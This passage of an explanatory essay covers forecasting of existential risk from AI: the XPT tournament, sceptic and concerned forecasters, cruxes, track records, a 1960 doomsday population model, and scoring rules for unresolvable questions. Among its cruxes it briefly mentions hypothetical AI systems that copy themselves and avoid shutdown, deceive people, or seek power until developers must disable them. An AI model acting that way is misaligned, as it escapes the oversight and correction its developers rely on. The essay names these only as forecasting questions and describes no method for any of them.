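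The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Alexander asks whether its forecasts are now out of date. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but according to a leak, GPT-4 had cost $63 million by 2023. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% in about a year. A proportional rise would have taken the superforecasters' estimate from 2% to about 5%, but Alexander doubts that they would have raised it that much, because most of them already expected AGI by 2100 and were sceptical about what would follow. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the specialists and superforecasters performed about equally well overall on the 38 shorter-range questions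 that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and only one subject. It recruited 11 sceptics who had given very low forecasts in the XPT, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. Critics had said that the XPT's experts did not represent the case for concern very well, so for the other side the institute recruited 11 specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and by other effective altruists.

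Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and joined video calls, some with outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. It did not include a future in which humanity was prosperous but had lost control of its future.

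The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each median moved by about a fifth of its starting value, and the concerned group's was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4, so some of the movement did not come from the debate.

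According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both sides could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain why they still disagreed. They may have needed more time, but Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have succeeded where 80 failed. The institute deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap doesn't indicate how common such disagreement is, but the experiment does show how little the gap shrank.

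### The questions that might change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change somebody's estimate for 2100. For each crux, they gave the probability of a "yes" and said what they would believe about the risk after a "yes" and after a "no".

One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put the chance of this at about 1%, and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. Those answers imply that a "no" would lower their estimate only to about 0.09%, so the sceptics expected to learn almost nothing from the question. The concerned participants would find a "no" reassuring, since it would mean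 years of progress without the abilities they feared.

The institute calculated that the answer would reduce the typical pair's disagreement by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. No other question's answer would reduce it much more. This is not very surprising, because if two people knew of a single question whose answer would bring them together, they would already have argued about its likely answer, and would probably disagree less.

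The institute gives an example of a fairly good crux for a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. The crux is an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 25%. Such a question is worth 5% to 10% as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will occur, and at least half of the participants in each group had a question that good.

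The two sides mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's highest-ranked cruxes tended to be about alignment research, but a war between major powers also mattered to them, perhaps because it could start a race to build more powerful AI. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power harmfully. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI's progress, which take up much of the public argument, hardly mattered to either side. Both did care whether their own peers would change their minds.

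The participants considered one question at a time. Thirty yes-or-no questions have over a billion combinations of answers, and nobody could say how they would respond to each. Several surprises in the same direction might shift people's views much more than any one of them would. People may also misjudge how they would react, and Karger knows of no good data on whether they can predict their own reactions.

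### A thousand years instead of a hundred

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. Their forecasts for a range of bad outcomes from AI came closest when the institute extended the period to the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving 30% and the concerned group 40%. They disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

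Karger concludes that both groups are worried about AI and disagree mainly about timing. The XPT figures support him to some extent, because the gap between the groups also shrank there for later deadlines. But the thousand-year question counted a halving of the population and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10, as well as extinction. A sceptic could therefore answer 30% because of the chance of a miserable future for many people, while giving extinction almost no chance.

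Timing is still part of the explanation. At a constant rate, a 30% risk over a thousand years is about 2.7% by 2100. The sceptics put the risk of existential catastrophe by then at 0.12%, less than a twentieth of that. Either they thought most of the bad outcomes would leave humanity alive, or they expected most of the danger to come after this century, and quite possibly both.

These forecasts rested on different views of how the world works. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps, which sceptics doubted could predict much. In the XPT, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI had also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. That may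 reflect temperament, a general belief that civilisation is fragile, or the reasonable thought that AI would make the other dangers worse. Karger would like to ask both sides how close the world came to nuclear disaster in the Cold War, because their answers might predict their views on AI.

### When informed people go on disagreeing

People who start from the same assumptions and share all their evidence should end up with similar probabilities. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the participants instead looked for evidence that they were right, and did so more freely on distant questions, where no result would come soon enough to embarrass them. In support, the researchers report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried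 other participants were.

The overestimate counts against those forecasters because it shows they had misread their colleagues. The extreme long-range forecasts are weaker evidence against them, since someone who thinks the danger will come from systems nobody has built yet should give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. Bias could also have kept the superforecasters from changing their estimates.

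Given the same evidence, 3% and 0.38% can't both be good estimates of the same risk, so at least one group weighed the evidence badly. The disagreement doesn't show which group did, or give any reason to think the right figure lies between the two. Karger warns that people may be poor at telling one chance in a thousand from one in a million, in which case both medians could be far too high. Both could also be too low. The failure to persuade doesn't show that the arguments were bad, because people can reject a sound argument when they distrust that kind of argument.

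Alexander's own estimate was a 33% chance of extinction from AI, far above either group's. He was tempted to defer to people with such good records, but McCluskey's account of their reasoning made him less willing to do so. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%. He pointed out that both groups in the tournament had done much the same, hardly changing their estimates after hearing that equally qualified people disagreed with them.

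The groups agreed more about what to do. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk". When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share. AI also came first when they were asked how to spend $50 billion in a world that was doing nothing about any of the risks, except among superforecasters at the end of the tournament, who put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

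## Does a record on short-range questions show whom to believe?

AI experts and superforecasters argued for four months without settling whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% was the better estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Their records on questions with known answers might help. If the most accurate forecasters of the next few years also tended to give high odds of extinction, or low ones, that would be a reason to trust their odds more.

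By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had come due, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart on these questions, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public who answered the same questions did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The tournament's participants therefore had some skill, but neither superforecasters nor experts were clearly more accurate than the other group.

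Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did better than individuals, but there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend. The institute says this is because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would always give extinction a probability of zero. Its good score on these 38 questions is no reason to accept that estimate, and a forecaster who did well by tending to predict no change deserves little extra trust about extinction either.

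The institute then divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This rules out a strong link between participants' scores and how worried they were, but a weaker link could have gone undetected. With 169 participants, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.15. Luck also strongly affects a score based on 38 questions. If a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would appear as a correlation of 0.15 between score and worry.

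### Surprises about AI

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
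|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong every time. The four results aren't independent, because rapid progress in language models drove all four. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but the evidence is much weaker than that. The olympiad result alone favours the experts by less than 4 to 1.

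Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

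Forecasts of AI progress have continued to be too low. The institute's later Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, forecast a score of 14% for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. An AI system has already scored 33%.

Benchmarks are imperfect measures of ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that the leading ones often saturate within two years of release, and that test questions have turned up in the data used to train AI systems. Some of the surprising results may therefore come from systems that had already seen the answers. That is a weak explanation for the olympiad results, because the olympiad sets new problems every year.

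### Why a capable AI need not be a deadly one

A forecaster can underestimate AI's progress without underestimating the risk of extinction. Forecasting extinction from AI requires estimating how capable AI will become and judging what it would then do to people, and benchmark scores can be used to check only the estimate of capability. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the XPT's participants disagreed less about near-term AI developments than about AI's dangers.

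In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI by 2070. Even then, it was only half the estimate the AI experts gave without that assumption.

A superforecaster who became certain of AGI might have to change more than that. One who dismissed language models as hype in 2022 may also have relied on that low opinion when judging how dangerous AGI would be, and should then reconsider both parts of the forecast. But a mathematics competition gives very little reason to revise an estimate that was low because reaching every remote island would be difficult.

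### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

The XPT questions that have come due were about events at most three years ahead. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts for up to 25 years ahead. Tetlock had collected them from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

Each round covered 21 states or groups that might acquire nuclear weapons. Participants estimated the chance that each would openly declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers chose these subjects because nuclear status and borders change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. Within 25 years, the event in question had happened for five of the 42 nuclear questions and nine of the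 40 border questions.

Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists in each subject with well-educated participants who specialised in something else. They counted four people as specialists in nuclear proliferation in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and nine as specialists in border disputes in 1997.

| Measure, all deadlines together | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
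|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% | 24% | 27% |
| Forecasts below 50% that proved wrong | 2% | 4% | 9% | 10% |

Expertise helped a good deal on questions about nuclear weapons but not at all on questions about borders. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, reports that the specialists' lead on nuclear weapons grew as the deadline moved further away. If one state that went nuclear within 25 years and one that didn't were chosen at random, the specialists would have given the first a higher probability about 97% of the time, and non-specialists about 89% of the time.

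Tetlock's team found that forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons on average, but that specialists did so less than everyone else. People often suspect specialists of exaggerating the danger they study, since their careers depend on it, and the team had expected to find some of this. One small study on one subject can't show whether AI experts exaggerate, but it does show that specialists don't always do so.

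The researchers suggest that specialists did better on nuclear weapons because scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than anyone understands why borders move. One participant wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but powerful forces deterred them. The same person thought India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006. The specialists kept their lead even when the researchers looked only at the states that did go nuclear, so it didn't come only from ruling out unlikely states such as Sweden.

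The question of extinction from AI seems more like the border questions. Specialists may well know more about what it takes to build a powerful AI system, and their smaller errors on the benchmarks are consistent with that. But there is no established science of what happens to humanity once such a system exists.

The study also has a flaw that matters a great deal for extinction forecasts. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and had about a minute per country. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. People who believed 3% and people who believed 0.38% would both have had to enter zero, so the study can't show whether anyone can tell such small probabilities apart 25 years ahead.

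### Nuclear war and the luck of the record

In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that somebody would use at least one nuclear weapon in combat. These were the average answers:

| Period | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The proliferation specialists' figures for 10 and 100 years imply almost the same yearly risk, about 0.5%. The other participants' 10-year figure implies about 1.4% a year, or 75% over a century, but their 100-year figure was only 42%. Averaging people with very different views could explain some of that gap, but it fits the study's wider finding that the specialists were better at adding up risk over time.

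No one used a nuclear weapon in combat in those 25 years, so the specialists have the better record so far, with an average Brier score of 0.01 against 0.06. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the same forecasts would have scored 0.85 and 0.73, and the specialists would have looked worse. We can't tell whether the specialists were better forecasters or just lucky, because even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a nuclear war.

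The better record also doesn't help in choosing between the two groups' forecasts for 50 and 100 years, because those were nearly the same. Forecasts of who would get nuclear weapons were almost unrelated to forecasts of their use, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.15. A moderate link could easily go undetected in a sample of 34 people. Still, these forecasters appear to have treated the spread of a dangerous technology and the disaster it might cause as separate questions, and AI forecasters have the same reason to do so.

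### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

Scientists have also published long-range forecasts of doom. In one of the best known, in *Science* in 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois argued that world population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* described von Foerster as the latest person "to cry extinction of the human race".

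The simplest model of a growing population assumes a constant growth rate. If N is the population and a is the growth rate, then dN/dt = aN, and N grows exponentially. It becomes very large but never infinite. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought that humans were different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population would find better ways to feed and protect itself. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population:

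a = a₀N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to be found from the data. The equation becomes dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k). Its solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where K = (k/a₀)^k and t₀ is the date at which the denominator reaches zero. With k close to 1, the population doubles whenever the time left until t₀ halves. Each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

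The three researchers fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They found k = 0.99, K = 179 billion and a date of t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The curve was typically off by only about 7%, over a period in which population grew more than tenfold. They also calculated that Charlemagne, using the data of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so the forecast seemed to be getting more precise as the data improved.

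For three decades the curve continued to look accurate. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby reported in *Science* that world population was "still ahead of schedule". The next table compares the curve with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Curve | Actual | Yearly growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
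| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 15.5% |

*End of the world in 2026?* dates the break to around 2000, when the data visibly diverge from the curve. But the growth law had failed much earlier. It requires the growth rate to rise with the population, and the actual rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell. By 1987 it was about 1.8%, when the law required 2.5%. The total population was still above the curve in 1987 only because it had grown faster than the curve in the years after 1960. Someone who checked only the total would not have seen that the law had been wrong for two decades.

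The margin of 5.5 years was misleading too, because it assumed the law was right and did not allow for the chance that it would stop holding. The fit was also less decisive than it looked, since *End of the world in 2026?* gets a reasonable match with k = 1.17 and doomsday around 2100.

The 1960 forecast applied only if past growth continued, and von Foerster and his colleagues recommended roughly halving the birth rate to prevent that. Their tone was also partly playful. They can't have expected an infinite population, so it is more useful to check whether growth kept accelerating for most of the time until 2026, and the acceleration stopped within about a decade.

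Other long-range population forecasts have done well. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes one from 1980 that put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, only about 3% too high. One success doesn't show how accurate such forecasts usually are. Open Philanthropy also found that many old forecasts are too vague to score or depend on information that is hard to get, so the record of long-range forecasting has large gaps.

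The mistaken forecast of 1960 was alarming, but a reassuring forecast can fail in the same way if it relies on humanity's long survival and the causes of that survival no longer hold.

### From three years to a hundred

People who give low probabilities to dramatic events tend to score well on short-range questions, because in most short periods nothing dramatic happens. Suppose there are 38 independent questions about disasters, each with a true probability of 3%. One forecaster correctly says 3% every time and another says 0.38%. There is a 31% chance that none of the disasters happens, and if none does, the record would favour the second forecaster by almost 3 to 1, even though the first was right. If exactly one disaster happened, the record would favour the first by about 3 to 1. A test of this size can't reliably separate 3% from 0.38%, the final figures of the XPT's groups, even when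 the questions are about ordinary disasters, which people survive and can score.

Lack of practice is another reason to doubt that short-range skill carries over to forecasts of human extinction. Forecasters improve by finding out how wrong they were, which a superforecaster can do hundreds of times on questions about elections or oil prices. Nobody has ever had that feedback on a forecast of human extinction. Past frequencies don't help either, because humans have never gone extinct.

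Tetlock's team suggest that the habits that help forecasters win short tournaments might be a handicap over longer periods. The best forecasters might handle ordinary variation well but be badly prepared for rare, extreme events. This is speculation, but neither the XPT's first results nor the 25-year study gives any reason to dismiss it.

Track records still deserve some weight. Tetlock and colleagues point out that giving them none would mean being certain that some break with the past had made them useless as evidence. A person who has shown good judgement over 25 years probably deserves a little more trust about the next 50 than one who has shown none. In the XPT, though, experts and superforecasters scored about the same, so their records give almost no reason to trust one group over the other, even for someone who gives track records a lot of weight.

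More XPT questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

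## How can forecasters be rewarded when the outcome will never be scored?

A good scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to work hard and say what they think. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the probability of an event is p and reports q expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q equals p. On an ordinary question, then, Ben does best by reporting the 10% he believes. On an extinction question nobody would be left to apply the first term, and the second is smallest when q is zero, so a prize based on the outcome would pay him to answer zero without doing any research.

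Researchers have instead looked at scoring forecasters on how well they predict a second group's forecasts, the spread of opinion among respondents, or earlier events that would change a forecast of extinction.

### Predicting the other team

The XPT's organisers used reciprocal scoring for their long-range questions. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, in which organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into two teams that do not communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

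Suppose the five members of the other team put the risk of extinction at 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 8%. Their median is 1%. Ada, who said 1%, gets the full prize. Ben, who said 10%, misses by nine percentage points and has a squared error of 81. The organisers can pay both of them the next day. A third forecaster who said 0.001% would have a squared error of just under 1, almost as good as Ada's, so for tiny probabilities the organisers would do better to measure the distance on a logarithmic scale.

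Ada earns nothing for being right, but if she expects the other team to be skilled and careful, the best way to guess their answer is to work out the right one. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on when they have to match one another without talking.

A lazy answer can also be a Schelling point. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. If all three say zero, none gains by changing alone. This stops working if Anna always does the modelling, the others know that somebody does, and everyone expects careful modelling to lead to the same number. Bob and Charlie then have to do the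 modelling too to win.

The last of those conditions is doubtful for extinction, where careful people have reached very different numbers. The paper's mathematical model shows why this matters. A forecaster cares about the truth with weight α, and the prize makes her care about matching the others with weight π. Her best report is

(α × her own estimate + π × the average she expects from the others) / (α + π)

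Forecasters can be offered a prize for answering close to the average of the others' answers. If everyone has independent and unbiased evidence, a forecaster expects that average to match her own belief, so she reports what she believes. But suppose Ben believes the probability is 10%, expects the others to average 0.5%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth. His best report is (10 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 1.45%. A bigger prize would lead him to do more research, but it would also move his answer closer to what he expects others to say.

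Large teams reduce one version of this problem. If each member of a team of 50 has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it, so a forecaster who has found it can safely use it. A large team helps when people lack facts, but much less when they weigh the same facts differently.

### Does it work on questions with answers?

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would have answers by the end of the month, such as the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly divided 1,284 online participants into three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes by trying to forecast accurately, and another by trying to match a panel of superforecasters. The control group could win $100 only in a lottery.

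The researchers measured errors in standard deviations from the control group's average, so a lower number means a smaller error. The median was −0.53 for the group rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for the group rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates instead of the middle one, rewarding accuracy worked slightly better (−0.61 against −0.51).

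This is good evidence that people will work for a reciprocal prize. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the participants knew they were predicting the forecasts of people with excellent records on this kind of question.

A second study used two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters each. In August 2020 they predicted American deaths from COVID-19 under 13 possible policies, including a mask mandate and a three-week stay-at-home order. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83.

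Their forecasts of the death toll without any new policy were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by 29 September. The median forecaster had given a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths that year. If the other team's median was also near 110,000, a forecaster who foresaw the real toll would have lost money by reporting it.

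The study had no comparison group of forecasters paid for accuracy, and such a group might have made the same mistake. Still, it shows that two independent teams can agree closely about a subject while being badly wrong about part of it. The teams had read many of the same models and news reports. Two teams forecasting extinction would also rely on many of the same sources, and their forecasts could never be checked against an actual death toll.

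Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, with an average difference of about 15%. All seven said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's median, even where it might be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the people in the XPT who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of risk, but people can also predict a sceptical group's views well just because they share them.

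### A share of the panel is not a probability

The institute's LEAP survey used a delayed version of this idea. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer. Since people may disagree even in 2030 about which scenario fits best, LEAP asked its panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one in December 2030.

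The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different claim. Consider two panellists:

- Clara thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, everyone on the panel will recognise it, and otherwise nobody will choose that description.
- David is certain that progress will be moderate, but he expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway.

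Both of them expect an average of 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", although David thinks rapid progress will not happen. Expected shares and probabilities also differ in elections, where a candidate whom everyone expects to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

Readers pointed out the mistake in late 2025, and the institute changed both its report and its public summary. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The 28% figure for slow progress needed the same correction. The survey didn't ask for the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, so nobody can recover them from the published averages.

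The three descriptions also covered only a few of the ways AI might develop. Even an accurate probability that "rapid" would be the best match would differ from the probability that everything in that description comes true.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. It asks each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Someone who gives answer k receives the score

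ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of respondents who give answer j, yⱼ is the share this respondent predicted, and ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first part is positive when an answer is more common than the group predicted. The second part penalizes inaccurate predictions and is zero when the prediction is exactly right. α sets the weight of the second part.

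The formula rewards surprisingly common answers because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose the question is whether the risk of extinction by 2100 is above 1%, and everyone knows that either 60% or 20% of people believe the answer is yes, with both equally likely. A person who believes "yes" should treat her own belief as evidence for the 60% figure and give it a 75% chance, so she expects 50% of respondents to believe "yes". A person who believes "no" should give the 60% figure a one-in-three chance, so he expects only 33% to believe "yes".

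The group's typical prediction for "yes" falls between 33% and 50%. The believer thus expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, and by the same logic the sceptic expects this of "no". If everyone else answers honestly and the group is very large, these are the scores each can expect from the first part of the formula:

| | Answers "yes" | Answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Believes "yes" | 0.11 | −0.19 |
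| Believes "no" | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both do best by telling the truth, and nobody has to find out whether humanity survives.

The argument needs a large group. Among five respondents, each person's answer is a fifth of the total, so people can make an answer more common just by giving it. Experiments with 30 to 50 participants have gone reasonably well, and later researchers designed a version for yes-or-no questions that needs only three people. But that version is very sensitive to another assumption, that everyone starts with the same view of how opinions might be distributed. *Collective Revelation* describes truth serums of this kind as requiring personal beliefs that come from independent random events, with a distribution that all respondents know.

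The formula works when forecasters' own opinions affect how they expect others to answer. That is probably not true of people who forecast extinction, since many have already seen one another's estimates. A forecaster who knows how the XPT's two groups answered learns little about other people from her own opinion. The believer and the sceptic would then predict almost the same share of people giving each answer, and the formula would give neither much reason to be honest.

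Participants can defeat this scoring method by coordinating. Suppose 20 out of 100 people honestly answer "yes" and everyone correctly predicts that 20% will. Everyone scores zero. If ten of the sceptics secretly agree to answer "yes" and predict the resulting 30%, they each score about 0.36. People who wanted to publicise or dismiss a danger could do this even if they didn't care about the money.

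MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* lists projects that apply the method to chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts, where researchers can eventually compare the answers with the facts. For extinction, the method could at most show what people honestly believe, which can be wrong even when the group is large.

### Looking for earlier signs

Another approach is to reward forecasts on cruxes like those in the institute's 2023 debate, because people should be alive to see the answers. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person how likely AI was to reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, and then which earlier events would raise or lower that estimate. A conditional tree links these events and shows how the estimate changes on each branch.

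The interviews produced 75 questions. To choose among them, the researchers needed a measure of how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. If p is the current estimate of extinction and q is the estimate after an answer, the size of the change is

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of the question is the average of D over the answers "yes" and "no", weighted by the probability of each. It can be expressed as a percentage of −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen.

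One of the questions asks whether, by 2030, AI systems will shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life. Freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year or preventing 5% of its adults from voting in a national election would count. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction was 0.25%, which would rise 13.4-fold to 3.35% if the event happened. If they gave the event a 1% chance, the estimate would fall to 0.22% if it didn't happen, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 0.25%. The question would then provide about 3.3% as much information as knowing for certain whether extinction will happen.

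The experts started at 16.8%, and the same event would multiply their estimate by 1.9, to about 32%. If they also gave the event a 1% chance, the question's answer would be worth only 0.15% as much to them as knowing the outcome for certain. At a 20% chance, it would be worth 4% as much. A question is most useful when its answer would change a forecast a lot and is hard to guess in advance.

The table shows how many times larger each group's estimate would become if the event happened.

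| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes many deaths and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 23.2 | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of ordinary life | 2030 | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| A serious case of deception by AI | 2030 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| High revenue from deep learning | 2030 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 2050 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| High investment in AI, poor signs on safety | 2070 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
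| AI makes purchases on its own | 2030 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The superforecasters found the question about many deaths the most informative, at 6.3% of certainty. Among questions for 2030, both groups ranked first the one about shutting people out of ordinary life. As in the 2023 debate, superforecasters mostly wanted to see concrete harm, while experts cared more about alignment. This time, the experts also gave weight to advanced abilities.

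The multipliers partly reflect each group's starting estimate, because a probability can't exceed 100%. An estimate of 16.8% can rise no more than sixfold, while one of 0.25% could rise 400-fold. If AI did shut people out of ordinary life, the experts' estimate would rise by about 15 percentage points and the superforecasters' by about three, and the two estimates would still differ almost tenfold.

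The rankings are tentative because only eight superforecasters and 11 experts took part, and only four to six experts answered each question. For every question, at least one respondent thought the answer would tell them little or nothing. The filtering also misjudged what the experts would value. To save time, McCaslin's team had five colleagues guess which questions experts would prefer. The experts' second choice for 2030, about AI making its own purchases, was in the final set only because the researchers had drawn it at random from the low-ranked questions, so they may have discarded better ones.

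The interviews nevertheless seem to have produced better questions than the popular ones on forecasting sites. McCaslin and colleagues compared the interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. The superforecasters judged the interview questions for 2030 to be nine times as informative on average. The popular questions were more often about how fast AI would advance and less often about harm.

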